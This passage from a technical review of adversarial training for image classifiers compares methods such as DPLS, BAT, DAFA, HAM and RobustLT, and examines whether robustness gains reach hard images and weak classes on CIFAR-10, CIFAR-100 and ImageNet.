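On CIFAR-10, uniform smoothing and DPLS softened the labels by almost the same amount on average, so the two-point difference between them comes from concentrating the smoothing on hard images. Clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 87.19% to 87.13%. DPLS also helped at smaller budgets, where removing hard images had slightly hurt. It raised robust accuracy from 71.96% to 74.01% at 4/255 and from 83.04% to 84.51% at 2/255. With TRADES at 8/255, the CIFAR-10 gain was smaller, from 54.08% to 55.19%.

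The SVHN result needs more caution. Robust accuracy rose from 52.88% to 76.53% under plain PGD, a gain of almost 24 points, but the gain was less than seven points under the stronger attack. Lee and colleagues compare this to gradient masking. They also set λ to 0.1 on SVHN, so the hardest image's label assigns 0.1 to each of the ten classes and contains no information about what the image shows.

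The same extreme setting also worked on CIFAR-10, with a robust accuracy of 53.92%. Average robustness therefore depends very little on whether the network learns the correct classes of the hardest training images. This fits the earlier finding that giving the hardest 5,000 images random labels hardly changed average robustness.

The gain also depended on how Lee and colleagues scored difficulty. When they used C-scores, which come from ordinary training, robust accuracy was 52.90%, and the gain was about half as large as when they counted mistakes in the adversarial run itself. Part of the benefit may come from identifying the images that the particular network being trained struggles with.

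Lee and colleagues also tested other remedies for robust overfitting in 200-epoch runs. Self-adaptive training reached 52.94% and DPLS 53.98%. Combining DPLS with weight averaging, which averages the network's weights during training, gave 55.91%. In the shorter runs, they also used the difficulty scores to give hard images less weight instead of softening their labels. This gave 53.20%, and clean accuracy fell by about a point. Giving an image less weight makes the network learn it more slowly, but training still pushes the network towards complete confidence.

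### Less weight for misleading images

Benign Adversarial Training (BAT), from Xu and colleagues, tries to spare only the hard images that do damage. It lowers the weight of a training image if the image is atypical and the network misclassifies it under attack. The weight depends on q, the highest probability that the network gives to a wrong class:

$$w = e^{-\alpha q}$$

Every other image keeps a weight of 1, including atypical images that the network already classifies correctly under attack. An atypical plate that the network classifies as an apple with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.45 when α = 1 and 0.20 when α = 2. Even at q = 1, the weights are 0.37 and 0.14 respectively, so BAT never removes an image entirely.

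Lower weights didn't fully stop the late decline on typical images, so Xu and colleagues added a second loss term that applies only to those images. It pulls internal representations of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

They report robust accuracy separately for typical and atypical test images, which few papers do, but those results use only PGD. In the table, the columns for all images give the lowest accuracy under any of four attacks, including AutoAttack. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for 50 classes of Tiny ImageNet.

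| Method | CIFAR-100: typical, atypical | CIFAR-100: all images | Tiny ImageNet: typical, atypical | Tiny ImageNet: all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, stopped early | 59.0%, 7.7% | 23.6% | 85.3%, 9.6% | 29.8% |
| TRADES | 57.1%, 10.9% | 23.9% | 77.4%, 9.6% | 27.0% |
| MART | 62.2%, 10.1% | 24.4% | 85.1%, 13.6% | 31.8% |
| BAT, α = 1 | 58.8%, 8.7% | 24.3% | 83.9%, 10.2% | 31.5% |
| BAT, α = 2 | 60.3%, 7.4% | 24.0% | 86.9%, 10.9% | 31.8% |

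BAT changed robust accuracy on atypical images by between −0.3 and +1.3 points compared with PGD training. It more clearly improved clean accuracy, which rose from 29.5% to 36.3% on atypical CIFAR-100 images with α = 1. BAT let training run to the end without losing robustness on typical images, so the network could learn to recognise more atypical ones.

MART did better than BAT on atypical images in both datasets. But its advantage over PGD training on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 3.0 points under the PGD attack to 0.8 under AutoAttack, so its figures for the two groups may be too high.

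With a wide network, BAT's average gains over PGD training were larger, at 2.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.3 points on Tiny ImageNet with α = 2. Xu and colleagues don't break those results down by group.

### Which half gets an average gain?

Average robust accuracy can rise whether the gap widens, narrows or stays the same. If the easy half gains E points and the hard half gains H, overall robust accuracy rises by (E + H)/2 and the gap changes by E − H. In the following invented example, every outcome raises the average by two points.

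| Outcome | Easy half | Hard half | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 24% | 52% | 56 points |
| Only the hard half gains | 80% | 28% | 54% | 52 points |
| Both halves gain equally | 82% | 26% | 54% | 56 points |
| Only the easy half gains | 84% | 24% | 54% | 60 points |
| The hard half loses | 86% | 22% | 54% | 64 points |

Lee and colleagues divide the classes of CIFAR-10 into five easier and five harder ones, based on which classes contain most of the easy and hard training images. They don't report test results for easy and hard images themselves. For TRADES, the figures below for the easier classes are derived from the overall average, since all classes have the same number of test images.

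| Training method | Easier classes: before, after DPLS | Harder classes: before, after DPLS | Gap: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 67.62%, 68.66% | 35.98%, 39.44% | 31.6, 29.2 points |
| TRADES | 68.6%, 70.2% | 39.52%, 40.16% | 29.1, 30.1 points |

With PGD training, the harder classes gained 3.5 points, three times as much as the easier ones. With TRADES, the easier classes gained more. Only the 3.5-point gain is clearly larger than chance, because sampling error alone could produce a difference of nearly two points in groups of 5,000 images.

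These figures suggest that DPLS helps the harder classes too, rather than neglecting them to help the easy ones. But the gain within the harder classes could have gone to their easier images. On the training set, DPLS made the network fit the hardest images less closely and the comparatively easy ones faster, which is consistent with this.

### Using easy images for robustness

Ge, Li and colleagues (2023) go further in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, asking more of easy images as well as less of hard ones. They score each CIFAR-10 image by a running average of the probability the network assigns to its correct class under attack. They call the lowest-scoring 30% accuracy-crucial and the highest-scoring 30% robustness-crucial, after the kind of performance each group mainly contributes to.

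On the test set, seven training methods, including self-adaptive training, MART and GAIRAT, differed mainly in clean accuracy on the low group and robust accuracy on the high group. Robust accuracy on the low group was around 15% for all of them, even though they treat hard examples in opposite ways. This result is partly due to the ranking, which already measures robustness.

Ge and colleagues tested what each group contributes in training by changing the weight of the TRADES robustness term for one group at a time, after the first cut in the learning rate. The default weight was 6. Lowering it to 4 on the low group reduced robustness less per point of clean accuracy gained than lowering it on the high group did. Raising it to 18 on the high group increased robustness more per point of clean accuracy lost than raising it on the low group did.

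Putting extra weight on the clean-accuracy term for the low group raised clean accuracy considerably but caused severe robust overfitting. Halving that weight reduced the overfitting but also lowered clean accuracy.

They therefore set the robustness weight of each image by its rank r among M training images, counted from the hardest:

$$\lambda_i = \lambda_{\min} + (\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})\,\frac{r_i-1}{M-1}$$

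With limits of 1 and 15, the hardest image gets a weight of 1, the median image about 8 and the easiest 15. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this weighting gave TRADES a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to 20-step PGD. Raising the upper limit, which gives easy images more weight, also reduced the decline late in training.

For training with one-step attacks, Ge and colleagues instead varied the size of the attack step, again using the smallest steps for the hardest images. They tested these networks with AutoAttack. FastAT is a basic one-step method, and GradAlign adds a penalty that discourages catastrophic overfitting.

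| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy: original, adjusted | Robust accuracy: original, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FastAT | 76.13%, 89.22% | 38.94%, 37.27% |
| CIFAR-10, GradAlign | 75.96%, 76.50% | 38.41%, 40.58% |
| CIFAR-100, FastAT | 48.47%, 61.29% | 16.93%, 16.75% |
| CIFAR-100, GradAlign | 48.65%, 49.78% | 17.03%, 17.38% |

The original FastAT figures were measured before catastrophic overfitting reduced its robust accuracy to zero. This overfitting didn't happen with the adjusted steps. GradAlign improved on both measures, although its robust gain on CIFAR-100 was tiny.

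All these gains in robust accuracy are averages. The method is designed to use hard images to raise clean accuracy and easy images to raise robustness, so it may well widen the gap in robust accuracy between the two even when the average improves.

### When to ask for less and when to ask for more

Asking less of a hard image is better when the image is mislabelled or ambiguous, or when a perturbation within the budget can destroy everything that identifies it. Weighting such an image more heavily would make the network memorize it, which could hurt performance on easier ones. But if the image is clear and its robust features are just rare, asking less gives up robustness that the network might have learned. A low score from the network doesn't distinguish these cases, because the network learns all of these images late and often gets them wrong.

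Smaller perturbation budgets can help separate useful hard images from those with wrong or ambiguous labels. Even the hardest CIFAR-10 images contain some features that survive perturbations of 2/255 but not 8/255. Attacking these images with small perturbations keeps those features in training, where removing the images would lose them. People can find many of the wrong and ambiguous labels by looking at the images, but the training loss alone isn't enough to identify them.

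Timing also matters. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, leaving hard images out from the start lowered the best robust accuracy. DPLS instead keeps the full labels until epoch 90 and softens them just before the network begins to memorize. Lee and colleagues found that waiting until epoch 100 made the gain slightly smaller, with a robust accuracy of 53.80%.

Heavier weights and softer labels can also work together, because they can act on different parts of the loss. The robustness term in TRADES doesn't use the label, so a trainer can weight consistency more heavily on a hard image while softening its label. Adding DPLS to MART, which already emphasises misclassified images, raised robust accuracy under adaptive auto attack from 52.19% to 53.18%.

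Ge and colleagues' method and ARoW, however, conflict directly. Both vary the strength of the TRADES robustness term by image, but ARoW strengthens it for the least robust images and Ge and colleagues' method for the most robust. Each improved on plain TRADES in its own tests. The evidence for ARoW's average gain is stronger because the gain held under AutoAttack, while the trade-off curves for Ge and colleagues' version of TRADES were measured using PGD. A direct comparison would involve training the same network architecture with each method and reporting AutoAttack results separately for the easier and harder halves of the test set, as ranked by a third model.

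## Do methods that protect the weakest classes reach the weakest examples?

Several training methods make the weakest class in a dataset much more robust, even under a strong attack, though some do so partly by making other classes less robust. It is much less clear whether the hardest images in that class benefit, because most of the variation in robustness is between images of the same class.

### Sorting images by class

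Researchers who study uneven robustness usually group images by class. The labels exist before anyone trains a model, so this grouping avoids the circularity of sorting images by a model's own results. It also requires no extra training runs, while a good difficulty score can require many.

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, measured robust accuracy by class on six datasets. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with PGD classified 52.1% of test images correctly under a PGD attack, with 25.3% for cats and 71.6% for cars. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy and cars the highest in all 20 combinations of four training methods and five attacks. The largest gap between classes was about 6 percentage points on MNIST and up to 80 on ImageNet.

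Two earlier papers had found the same pattern. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported a robust accuracy of 67% for cars and 17% for cats under PGD. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also found that adversarial training widens the gap between classes. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images for every class, so a shortage of cat images can't explain the low accuracy on cats.

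Adversarial training also reduces clean accuracy more for the weak classes. When Xu and colleagues (2020) switched from ordinary to adversarial training, the clean error rose from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats, but only from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars.

The choice of attack affects measured robust accuracy more for weak classes than for strong ones. Tian and colleagues strengthened PGD by multiplying the network's output scores by a constant, much like the test that exposed GAIRAT. The stronger attack lowered the robust accuracy of a network trained with MART from 35.4% to 26.3% for cats and from 37.7% to 27.5% for deer, but only from 78.0% to 77.1% for cars. Plain PGD can therefore exaggerate a gain on the weakest class.

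### Why similar classes are weak

Xu and colleagues (2020) explain the gap by how much the images within a class vary. In their model, two classes have centres equally far from zero, but one class is more spread out. Suppose a single measurement averages −2 in the compact class and +2 in the spread-out class, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. The attacker can shift the measurement by 1, and each classifier uses the threshold that minimises its average error.

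| Classifier | Threshold | Compact class: clean error | Spread-out class: clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on clean data | −0.25 | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| Best under attack | 0.09 | 1.8% | 10.1% |

The attack brings the two classes closer together, which moves the best threshold towards the spread-out class. The compact class becomes easier to classify and the spread-out class becomes harder. Under attack, the error is 13.9% for the compact class and 27.1% for the spread-out class.

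Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, found that this explanation doesn't fit CIFAR-10 well. Across the ten classes, robust accuracy had no apparent correlation with variance within the class, but it did correlate with average distance to the other classes. They measured variance and distance inside a trained network, so the short distances could result from confusion between classes rather than cause it.

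Their other experiment avoids that problem. They trained one network on cats and four other kinds of animal, and another on cats and four kinds of vehicle. Both networks used the same cat images, but cats were the weakest of the five classes in the first and the strongest in the second. A class can therefore be hard simply because the dataset contains another class that looks like it.

Attacks exploit this similarity even when they don't aim at any particular class. PGD pushes a picture of a dog mainly towards "cat", the wrong class with the highest predicted probability. Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, found that PGD made one CIFAR-10 classifier label over 40% of dog images as cats and over 40% of cat images as dogs.

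### DAFA moves weight between similar classes

DAFA stands for distance-aware fair adversarial training. It gives each class its own loss weight and perturbation budget, taking most of the extra weight for a hard class from the classes that resemble it. Training starts with 70 epochs of TRADES. The program then computes p_i(j), the average probability that the network gives to class j on attacked images of class i. The weight of class i is

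$$W_i = 1+\lambda\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\mathbb{1}[p_i(i)<p_j(j)]\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j)-\mathbb{1}[p_i(i)>p_j(j)]\,p_j(i)\,p_i(i)\Big)$$

where λ controls the size of the changes. For each pair of classes, the formula takes some weight from the easier class and gives it to the harder one, and the amount grows with how often the network confuses the harder class with the easier. The table shows an invented case with λ = 1 and a normal budget of 8/255.

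| True class | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Truck" | Weight | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.330 | 10.6/255 |
| Dog | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.805 | 6.4/255 |
| Truck | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.865 | 6.9/255 |

DAFA moves 0.24 of weight from dogs to cats and 0.045 from trucks to dogs. Dogs end up with the lowest weight, even though they are the second-hardest class. DAFA can thus protect the weakest class by taking weight from another weak class.

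The rest of training uses the loss

$$W_y\,L_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le W_y\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

where L_CE is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image and β the usual weight of the TRADES robustness term. A larger budget for cats makes the network treat a wider region around each cat as "cat", which moves the boundary towards the dogs.

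Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with adaptive auto attack, averaging over three training runs and the last five epochs of each. DAFA raised robust accuracy on the weakest class from 21.31% to 30.53%, while the average over all classes fell from 49.80% to 49.05%. Changing only the loss weights raised accuracy on the weakest class to 28.10%, and changing only the perturbation budgets raised it to 23.64%.

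The larger budgets helped only because TRADES also trains on clean images. With PGD training, which trains only on attacked images, changing the budgets lowered robust accuracy on the weakest class from 18.27% to 15.24%. Changing only the loss weights raised it to 25.45% and lowered average robust accuracy by just 0.12 points.

On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy on the weakest class rose from 1.33% to 2.33%, a gain of one image out of the 100 test images in each class. Picking the lowest of 100 classes this small also brings back some circularity, because a few unlucky test results can determine which class is lowest.

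### Did the other classes lose?

Earlier methods also change the weights or budgets of whole classes, but depend less on which classes resemble each other. Fair robust learning, from Xu and colleagues (2020), limits how far any class's error may exceed the average. Like TRADES, it separates errors on clean images from errors that only an attack causes. If either kind is too common in a class, training emphasizes that class more.

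Class-wise calibrated training (CFA) adapts the perturbation budget and regularisation strength for each class during training, and uses its own variant of weight averaging. Worst-class adversarial training (WAT) updates the class weights based on validation results.

Lee and colleagues (2024) ran all these methods and trained a TRADES baseline in each method's setting. The figures below come from adaptive auto attack on CIFAR-10. The column for the other nine classes is calculated from the overall average, which is possible because every class has 1,000 test images. The baselines for CFA and the last row also use weight averaging.

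| Method | Weakest class: before, after | Other nine: before, after | All classes: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair robust learning | 20.50%, 25.84% | 51.9%, 46.8% | 48.80%, 44.68% |
| WAT | 21.52%, 28.55% | 51.9%, 48.3% | 48.87%, 46.30% |
| CFA | 22.16%, 27.62% | 53.8%, 53.4% | 50.62%, 50.78% |
| DAFA | 21.31%, 30.53% | 53.0%, 51.1% | 49.80%, 49.05% |
| DAFA with weight averaging | 22.16%, 29.95% | 53.8%, 52.9% | 50.62%, 50.63% |

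Fair robust learning and DAFA narrow the gap between the weakest class and the rest by almost the same amount, 10.5 and 11.1 points. With fair robust learning, the weakest class gains about 53 correctly classified images and the other nine classes lose about 465 in total, so half of the narrowing comes from the other classes getting worse. With DAFA, the weakest class gains 92 and the others lose 167, so most of the narrowing comes from improvement in the weakest class. When DAFA is used with weight averaging, the gains and losses are almost equal.

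CFA comes closest to improving the weakest class without a loss elsewhere, but its class-specific settings account for little of the improvement. Adding those settings to ordinary weight averaging raised accuracy on the weakest class only from 22.16% to 23.16%. Switching to CFA's own variant of weight averaging raised it further, to 27.62%.

### Working on images instead of classes

FairAT is designed to narrow the gap between classes by targeting individual hard images. Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness is essential for robustness*, argue that hard examples give more detailed information about the gap than class averages do. FairAT identifies images with high cross-entropy loss and diversifies them by data augmentation, such as cropping or flipping, which alters training images but keeps their content recognisable.

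Giving a hard image more weight is like adding identical copies of it, which a network can memorize as easily as one. Different crops of the image are harder to memorize and may bring out patterns that it shares with others of its class. Augmentation should therefore help if the image is rare, but if its label is wrong, augmentation only produces more wrongly labelled images.

With WRN-28-10, a wide residual network, on CIFAR-10, FairAT improved average robustness by 2.13 points and robustness on the weakest class by 4.50. The other nine classes must then have gained about 1.9 points on average. With a wide network of the same depth, DAFA improved robustness on the weakest class by 8.0 points, but average robustness fell by about one point. However, FairAT's headline figures are given without naming the attack, while DAFA's were measured under a strong one.

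Hard adversarial example mining (HAM) drops easy images from training instead of diversifying hard ones. In *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) start it after 50 epochs of normal adversarial training. In each later epoch on CIFAR-10, they give zero weight to images that the network still classifies correctly after three steps of PGD. They continue the attack on the other images and give more weight to those for which any single step sharply changes the network's output scores.

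The table converts the error rates of Lin and colleagues into robust accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Weakest class | Strongest class | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 14.5% | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| CFA | 33.6% | 78.5% | 55.9% |
| HAM | 35.8% | 66.7% | 52.0% |

HAM improves on PGD training by 21 points for the weakest class and one point for the strongest, so it narrows the gap without lowering accuracy on the strongest class. HAM's gap between the strongest and weakest classes is also 14 points smaller than CFA's, but nearly 12 of those points come from HAM's lower accuracy on the strongest class.

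Ranking methods by the gap would also hide HAM's improvement on SVHN, where accuracy on the weakest class rose from 34.1% to 53.0%. The gap widened slightly because accuracy on the strongest class rose by 20 points.

All these HAM figures were measured with PGD attacks, which is a serious weakness. GAIRAT, which like HAM gave almost no weight to images that withstood its training attack, lost its apparent advantage under stronger attacks. The PGD baseline is low at 43.4% and had probably overfitted, so part of HAM's gain may come from avoiding robust overfitting.

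### Augmentation can affect classes differently

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, cite evidence that random cropping, a form of data augmentation, can raise average accuracy while greatly lowering it for certain classes. FairAT's approach could therefore create new weak classes while helping the old ones.

Amerehi and Healy tried changing the labels instead. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and labeled each attacked training image 0.97 for its true class and 0.03 for an extra output that marks the image as attacked. The table shows the average error over all classes under 40-step PGD and how much the error varied between classes.

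| Training | Average error under PGD | Standard deviation between classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.06% | 4.71 points |
| Adversarial | 70.32% | 15.77 points |
| Adversarial with the extra label | 32.70% | 15.33 points |

The extra label lowered the average error by nearly 38 points but hardly changed the differences between classes. The average gain is suspiciously large. It implies a robust accuracy of 67.3% at a budget of 0.03, which is almost 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The best ImageNet model that Scionis and colleagues tested reached only 53.9% at 4/255, though under a stronger attack. The extra label may have obscured the gradients that PGD relies on instead of making the network more resistant to perturbations.

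### When some classes are rare

In long-tailed data, a few classes have most of the training images and many classes have very few. Here one cause of weakness is known in advance. RobustLT, from Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, gives rarer classes larger perturbation budgets:

$$\varepsilon_y=(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon+\alpha\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{y'}P(y')\sqrt{\log K_{y'}}}$$

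K_y is the number of images in the largest class divided by the number in class y, P(y′) is the share of training images in class y′, and α controls how unequal the budgets are. If one class has 90% of the images and the other 10%, a normal budget of 8/255 with α = 0.1 becomes 7.2/255 for the common class and 15.2/255 for the rare one. The average over the training images stays at 8/255. RobustLT also increases the budgets gradually from zero early in training.

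Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class has ten times as many training images as its smallest. They report 20-step PGD results for the rarest 80% of classes.

| Starting method | Unchanged | With CFA | With DAFA | With RobustLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 13.28% | 15.41% | 15.23% | 16.32% |
| AT-BSL, a method for long-tailed data | 18.79% | 21.40% | 22.12% | 23.34% |

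RobustLT also improved average robust accuracy over all classes, and its gains held up under AutoAttack. But that average is a poor check for levelling down. The rarest 80% of classes make up most of it, so it would rise even if the common classes lost almost four times as many points as the rare ones gained.

RobustLT requires the number of training images in each class. Rare kinds of image within a class, such as cats seen from behind, have no labels of their own, so nobody can count them in the same way.

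### The gap within a class

Closing the gap between classes doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between easy and hard images. The invented example below has 100 images of cats and 100 of cars, and an independent score splits each class into 50 easy and 50 hard images.

| Images still correct under attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cats | 25 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Hard cats | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
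| Easy cars | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Hard cars | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Gap between classes | 20 points | 0 points |
| Gap between easy and hard images | 60 points | 80 points |

The new training method closes the gap between classes without making any group less robust, and it raises average robust accuracy from 40% to 50%. But robust accuracy on hard images does not improve, and the gap between easy and hard images grows by 20 points.

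The class figures of Tian and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much of the unevenness lies within classes. If each image counts as 1 when it withstands the attack and 0 when it doesn't, the variance of these outcomes splits into a part between classes and a part within them. For K classes of equal size with robust accuracies r_k and mean r̄,

$$\bar r(1-\bar r)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (r_k-\bar r)^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k(1-r_k)$$

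For their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the total is 0.250 and the part between classes is 0.022, or 9%. The remaining 91% includes both real differences between images of the same class and chance differences between training runs. Chance is unlikely to account for most of it, because the networks that Dong and colleagues trained with different seeds largely agreed on which training images were fragile.

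The gap between classes is also smaller than the gap between easy and hard images. In the results of Tian and colleagues, average robust accuracy is 65.0% for the five strongest classes and 39.4% for the five weakest, a gap of about 26 points. Yang, Kong and Kim ranked test images by a separate network's confidence under attack, and ARoW's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 50 points higher on the easier images than on the harder ones. The two studies used different networks and attacks, and that ranking already measures robustness, but classes clearly capture only part of the gap.

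Lin and colleagues argue that class weights are too coarse because easy and hard images in the same class pull the network in different directions. They measured the cosine similarity between the loss gradients of easy and hard images and found an average of −0.11, where a negative value means the gradients conflict. But they averaged over all pairs of easy and hard images, most of which probably come from different classes, so the result doesn't show that gradients conflict within a class. They also found that classes with more easy images are more robust, but that follows almost directly from defining an easy image as one that withstands the first steps of PGD.

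No published result appears to show how a class-based method affects the easy and hard images of the weakest class separately. DONE's scores on the three weakest classes are also class averages. After DAFA, about 305 of the 1,000 test images in the weakest CIFAR-10 class were classified correctly under attack, compared with 213 before. All of them could belong to the easier half of that class, with the 500 harder images still all misclassified under attack.

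Even then, part of the gain could count as progress on the hard half of the whole test set, because a cat image that is easy compared with other cat images may still be harder than most images of cars. A class-based method is likely to help the hard half more when more of its images come from weak classes. But class weights give a clear photograph of a cat the same weight as an almost unrecognisable one, so they put no extra emphasis on learning the second.

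## Do more data and larger models lift the hard half?

Extra training images and larger networks have raised average robust accuracy more than reweighting or softer labels have. On CIFAR-10, the gains are so large that the harder half of the test images must have become much more robust. The hardest quarter may still have gained nothing, and attacks change some of those images so much that people can't recognise the labelled class either.

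### The best models in 2026

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained this model, a very large wide residual network, with 300 million artificial images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The table compares it with earlier entries on the leaderboard.

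| Training method | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 2018 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| PGD training with early stopping, 2020 | None | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Training with unlabelled images, 2019 | Real, unlabelled | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Training with generated images, 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
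| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, so the models didn't become more robust by giving up clean accuracy. The leaderboard depends on researchers submitting their models, so stronger ones may exist.

In May 2026, the best robust accuracy for ImageNet listed on RobustBench's PyPI page was 59.68% at 4/255, achieved by Swin-L, a large transformer. Three early ResNet-50 models on the list score between 26.24% and 34.96%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) attributes recent ImageNet gains to larger models and the CIFAR-10 records to extra images. The list is consistent with the first claim. Among four ConvNeXt networks from one 2023 paper, robust accuracy rises from 49.46% for the smallest to 57.70% for the largest. However, the list doesn't give each model's training data, so extra images could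 explain some of the differences between papers.

### What the average implies for the hard half

A high enough average guarantees a minimum robust accuracy on the hard half. The best CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of at least 47.4% on any half of the test set, because a half containing all of its failures would have exactly that accuracy.

Under AutoAttack, the baseline ARoW model correctly classified 1,013 images in the two less robust groups, which Yang, Kong and Kim defined using a separate network. If those groups hold exactly half of the test set, the two models compare as follows.

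| | ARoW | Best leaderboard model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall robust accuracy | 55% | 73.7% |
| Harder half | 20% | at least 47.4% |
| Gap | 70 points | at most 52.6 points |

The exact size of the groups is uncertain, but even if they held only 42% of the test set, the harder images would still have gained at least 13 points. A weak attack can't explain the difference either. If a stronger attack lowered the best model to 70%, its hard half would still be at 40% or more, twice ARoW's figure. None of the reweighting or relabelling methods gains this much on hard images under a strong attack. But the two models differ in size, data and length of training, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these helped.

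The same arithmetic gives no floor above zero for the hardest quarter, because the best model fails on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, enough to include all 2,500 in that quarter. In the theory of Lee and colleagues, hard images have no robust features, and no mix of training data lifts robust accuracy on them above chance. The 47.4% floor for the hard half rules this out for that half as a whole, but the theory could still hold for the hardest fifth.

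On ImageNet the floor for the hard half is only 19.4%, which an early ResNet-50 might already have reached. On CIFAR-100 there is no floor, because the best model on RobustBench in April 2026 had a robust accuracy of 42.66%, which is below 50%. That model also trained on 50 million generated images. It is an open question whether they helped with the atypical CIFAR-100 images, on which robust accuracy stayed near 10% in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. RobustBench distributes many of its models, so a researcher could test this without training anything, by attacking those models on images sorted by C-score.

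### How extra images enter training

Adversarial training can use unlabelled images once an ordinary network, trained on the labelled ones, has guessed their labels. Prach and Lampert (2024) note in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that these guesses, called pseudo-labels, should be fairly accurate as long as nobody has attacked the images. Adversarial training then treats the pseudo-labels as correct. The ordinary network doesn't need to be robust, because adversarial training adds the robustness.

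Generated images usually come from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image over several steps. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model with TRADES on 500 million samples, with seven generated images for every real CIFAR-10 image. Each real image therefore appeared about 1,250 times, and each generated image only once or twice. The network had little chance to memorize a generated image, which should reduce robust overfitting. Another of their models, trained only on generated images, still had a robust accuracy of 71.7%.

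Comparing leaderboard entries roughly separates the effect of network size from that of the number of images. The columns below come from two 2021 papers, so their training recipes may also differ.

| Network | 1 million generated images | 100 million generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 56.66% | 58.50% |
| WRN-28-10 | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 66.10% |

The largest network scored about 7.5 points higher than the smallest, while using a hundred times as many images added two or three points. Better images seem to matter more than additional ones. The WRN-70-16 reached 70.69% with 50 million images from a newer generator, half as many images as in the table.

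### Do generated images include the rare kinds?

If some hard images are hard because the training set has too few like them, more data should help. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a cat from behind. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would include about five of these, and 300 million generated images would include about 30,000. Even if the generator produced such cats at a tenth of their natural rate, there would be 3,000.

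But the generator has to learn what these cats look like from the same five photographs, so it may produce close copies of them or generate typical cats instead. Unlabelled photographs can show unusual cats that aren't in the training set, but their pseudo-labels are most likely to be wrong on those images. With TRADES, a wrong pseudo-label affects only the clean term of the loss.

The usual quality score for generators would hardly register a missing rare kind. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of a network's internal features on real and generated images:

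$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where r stands for real and g for generated, and a lower score is better. If the generator omits a kind that makes up a small share p of the images, the mean shifts in proportion to p, so the first term grows with p². All else equal, a missing kind with a share of 0.1% adds only a ten-thousandth as much to that term as one with a share of 10%. The generators that Bartoldson and colleagues used had FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65, but even the best score is compatible with large omissions among rare images.

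A generator could target hard images. *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016) describes an early version of this idea, using "hard positives", which are altered images that still belong to their class but that the network gets wrong. The method pushes each training image in an adversarial direction by several different amounts, most of them larger than needed to fool the network. The paper reports that these images were better for training than the closest adversarial examples. But the work predates PGD training and AutoAttack, and, like the augmentation in FairAT, it alters existing photographs and doesn't add new images of a rare kind. A modern version might use a diffusion model to generate more images like those with high difficulty scores. This would also multiply any wrong labels among those images, so someone would have to check the labels first.

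### Robustness and the size of the training set

Prach and Lampert measured how robustness depends on the number of real training images by training networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. They used proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets, so every network received the same amount of computation.

Their networks are 1-Lipschitz, so the output scores never move farther than the input does in Euclidean distance. This makes robustness easy to prove. A perturbation of length ε can change the difference between two scores by at most √2·ε, so an image is safe if the correct class leads by more than that. They use ε = 36/255, which requires a lead of 0.20. The results are therefore lower bounds on robust accuracy, and they apply to a different kind of perturbation from the one on the leaderboard.

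On CIFAR-10, doubling the training set added about five points of certified robust accuracy. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the dataset size, except near chance and near 100%, where it flattened. More computation without more data helped much less. The networks could fit the training set robustly and failed only on new images, so they weren't too small.

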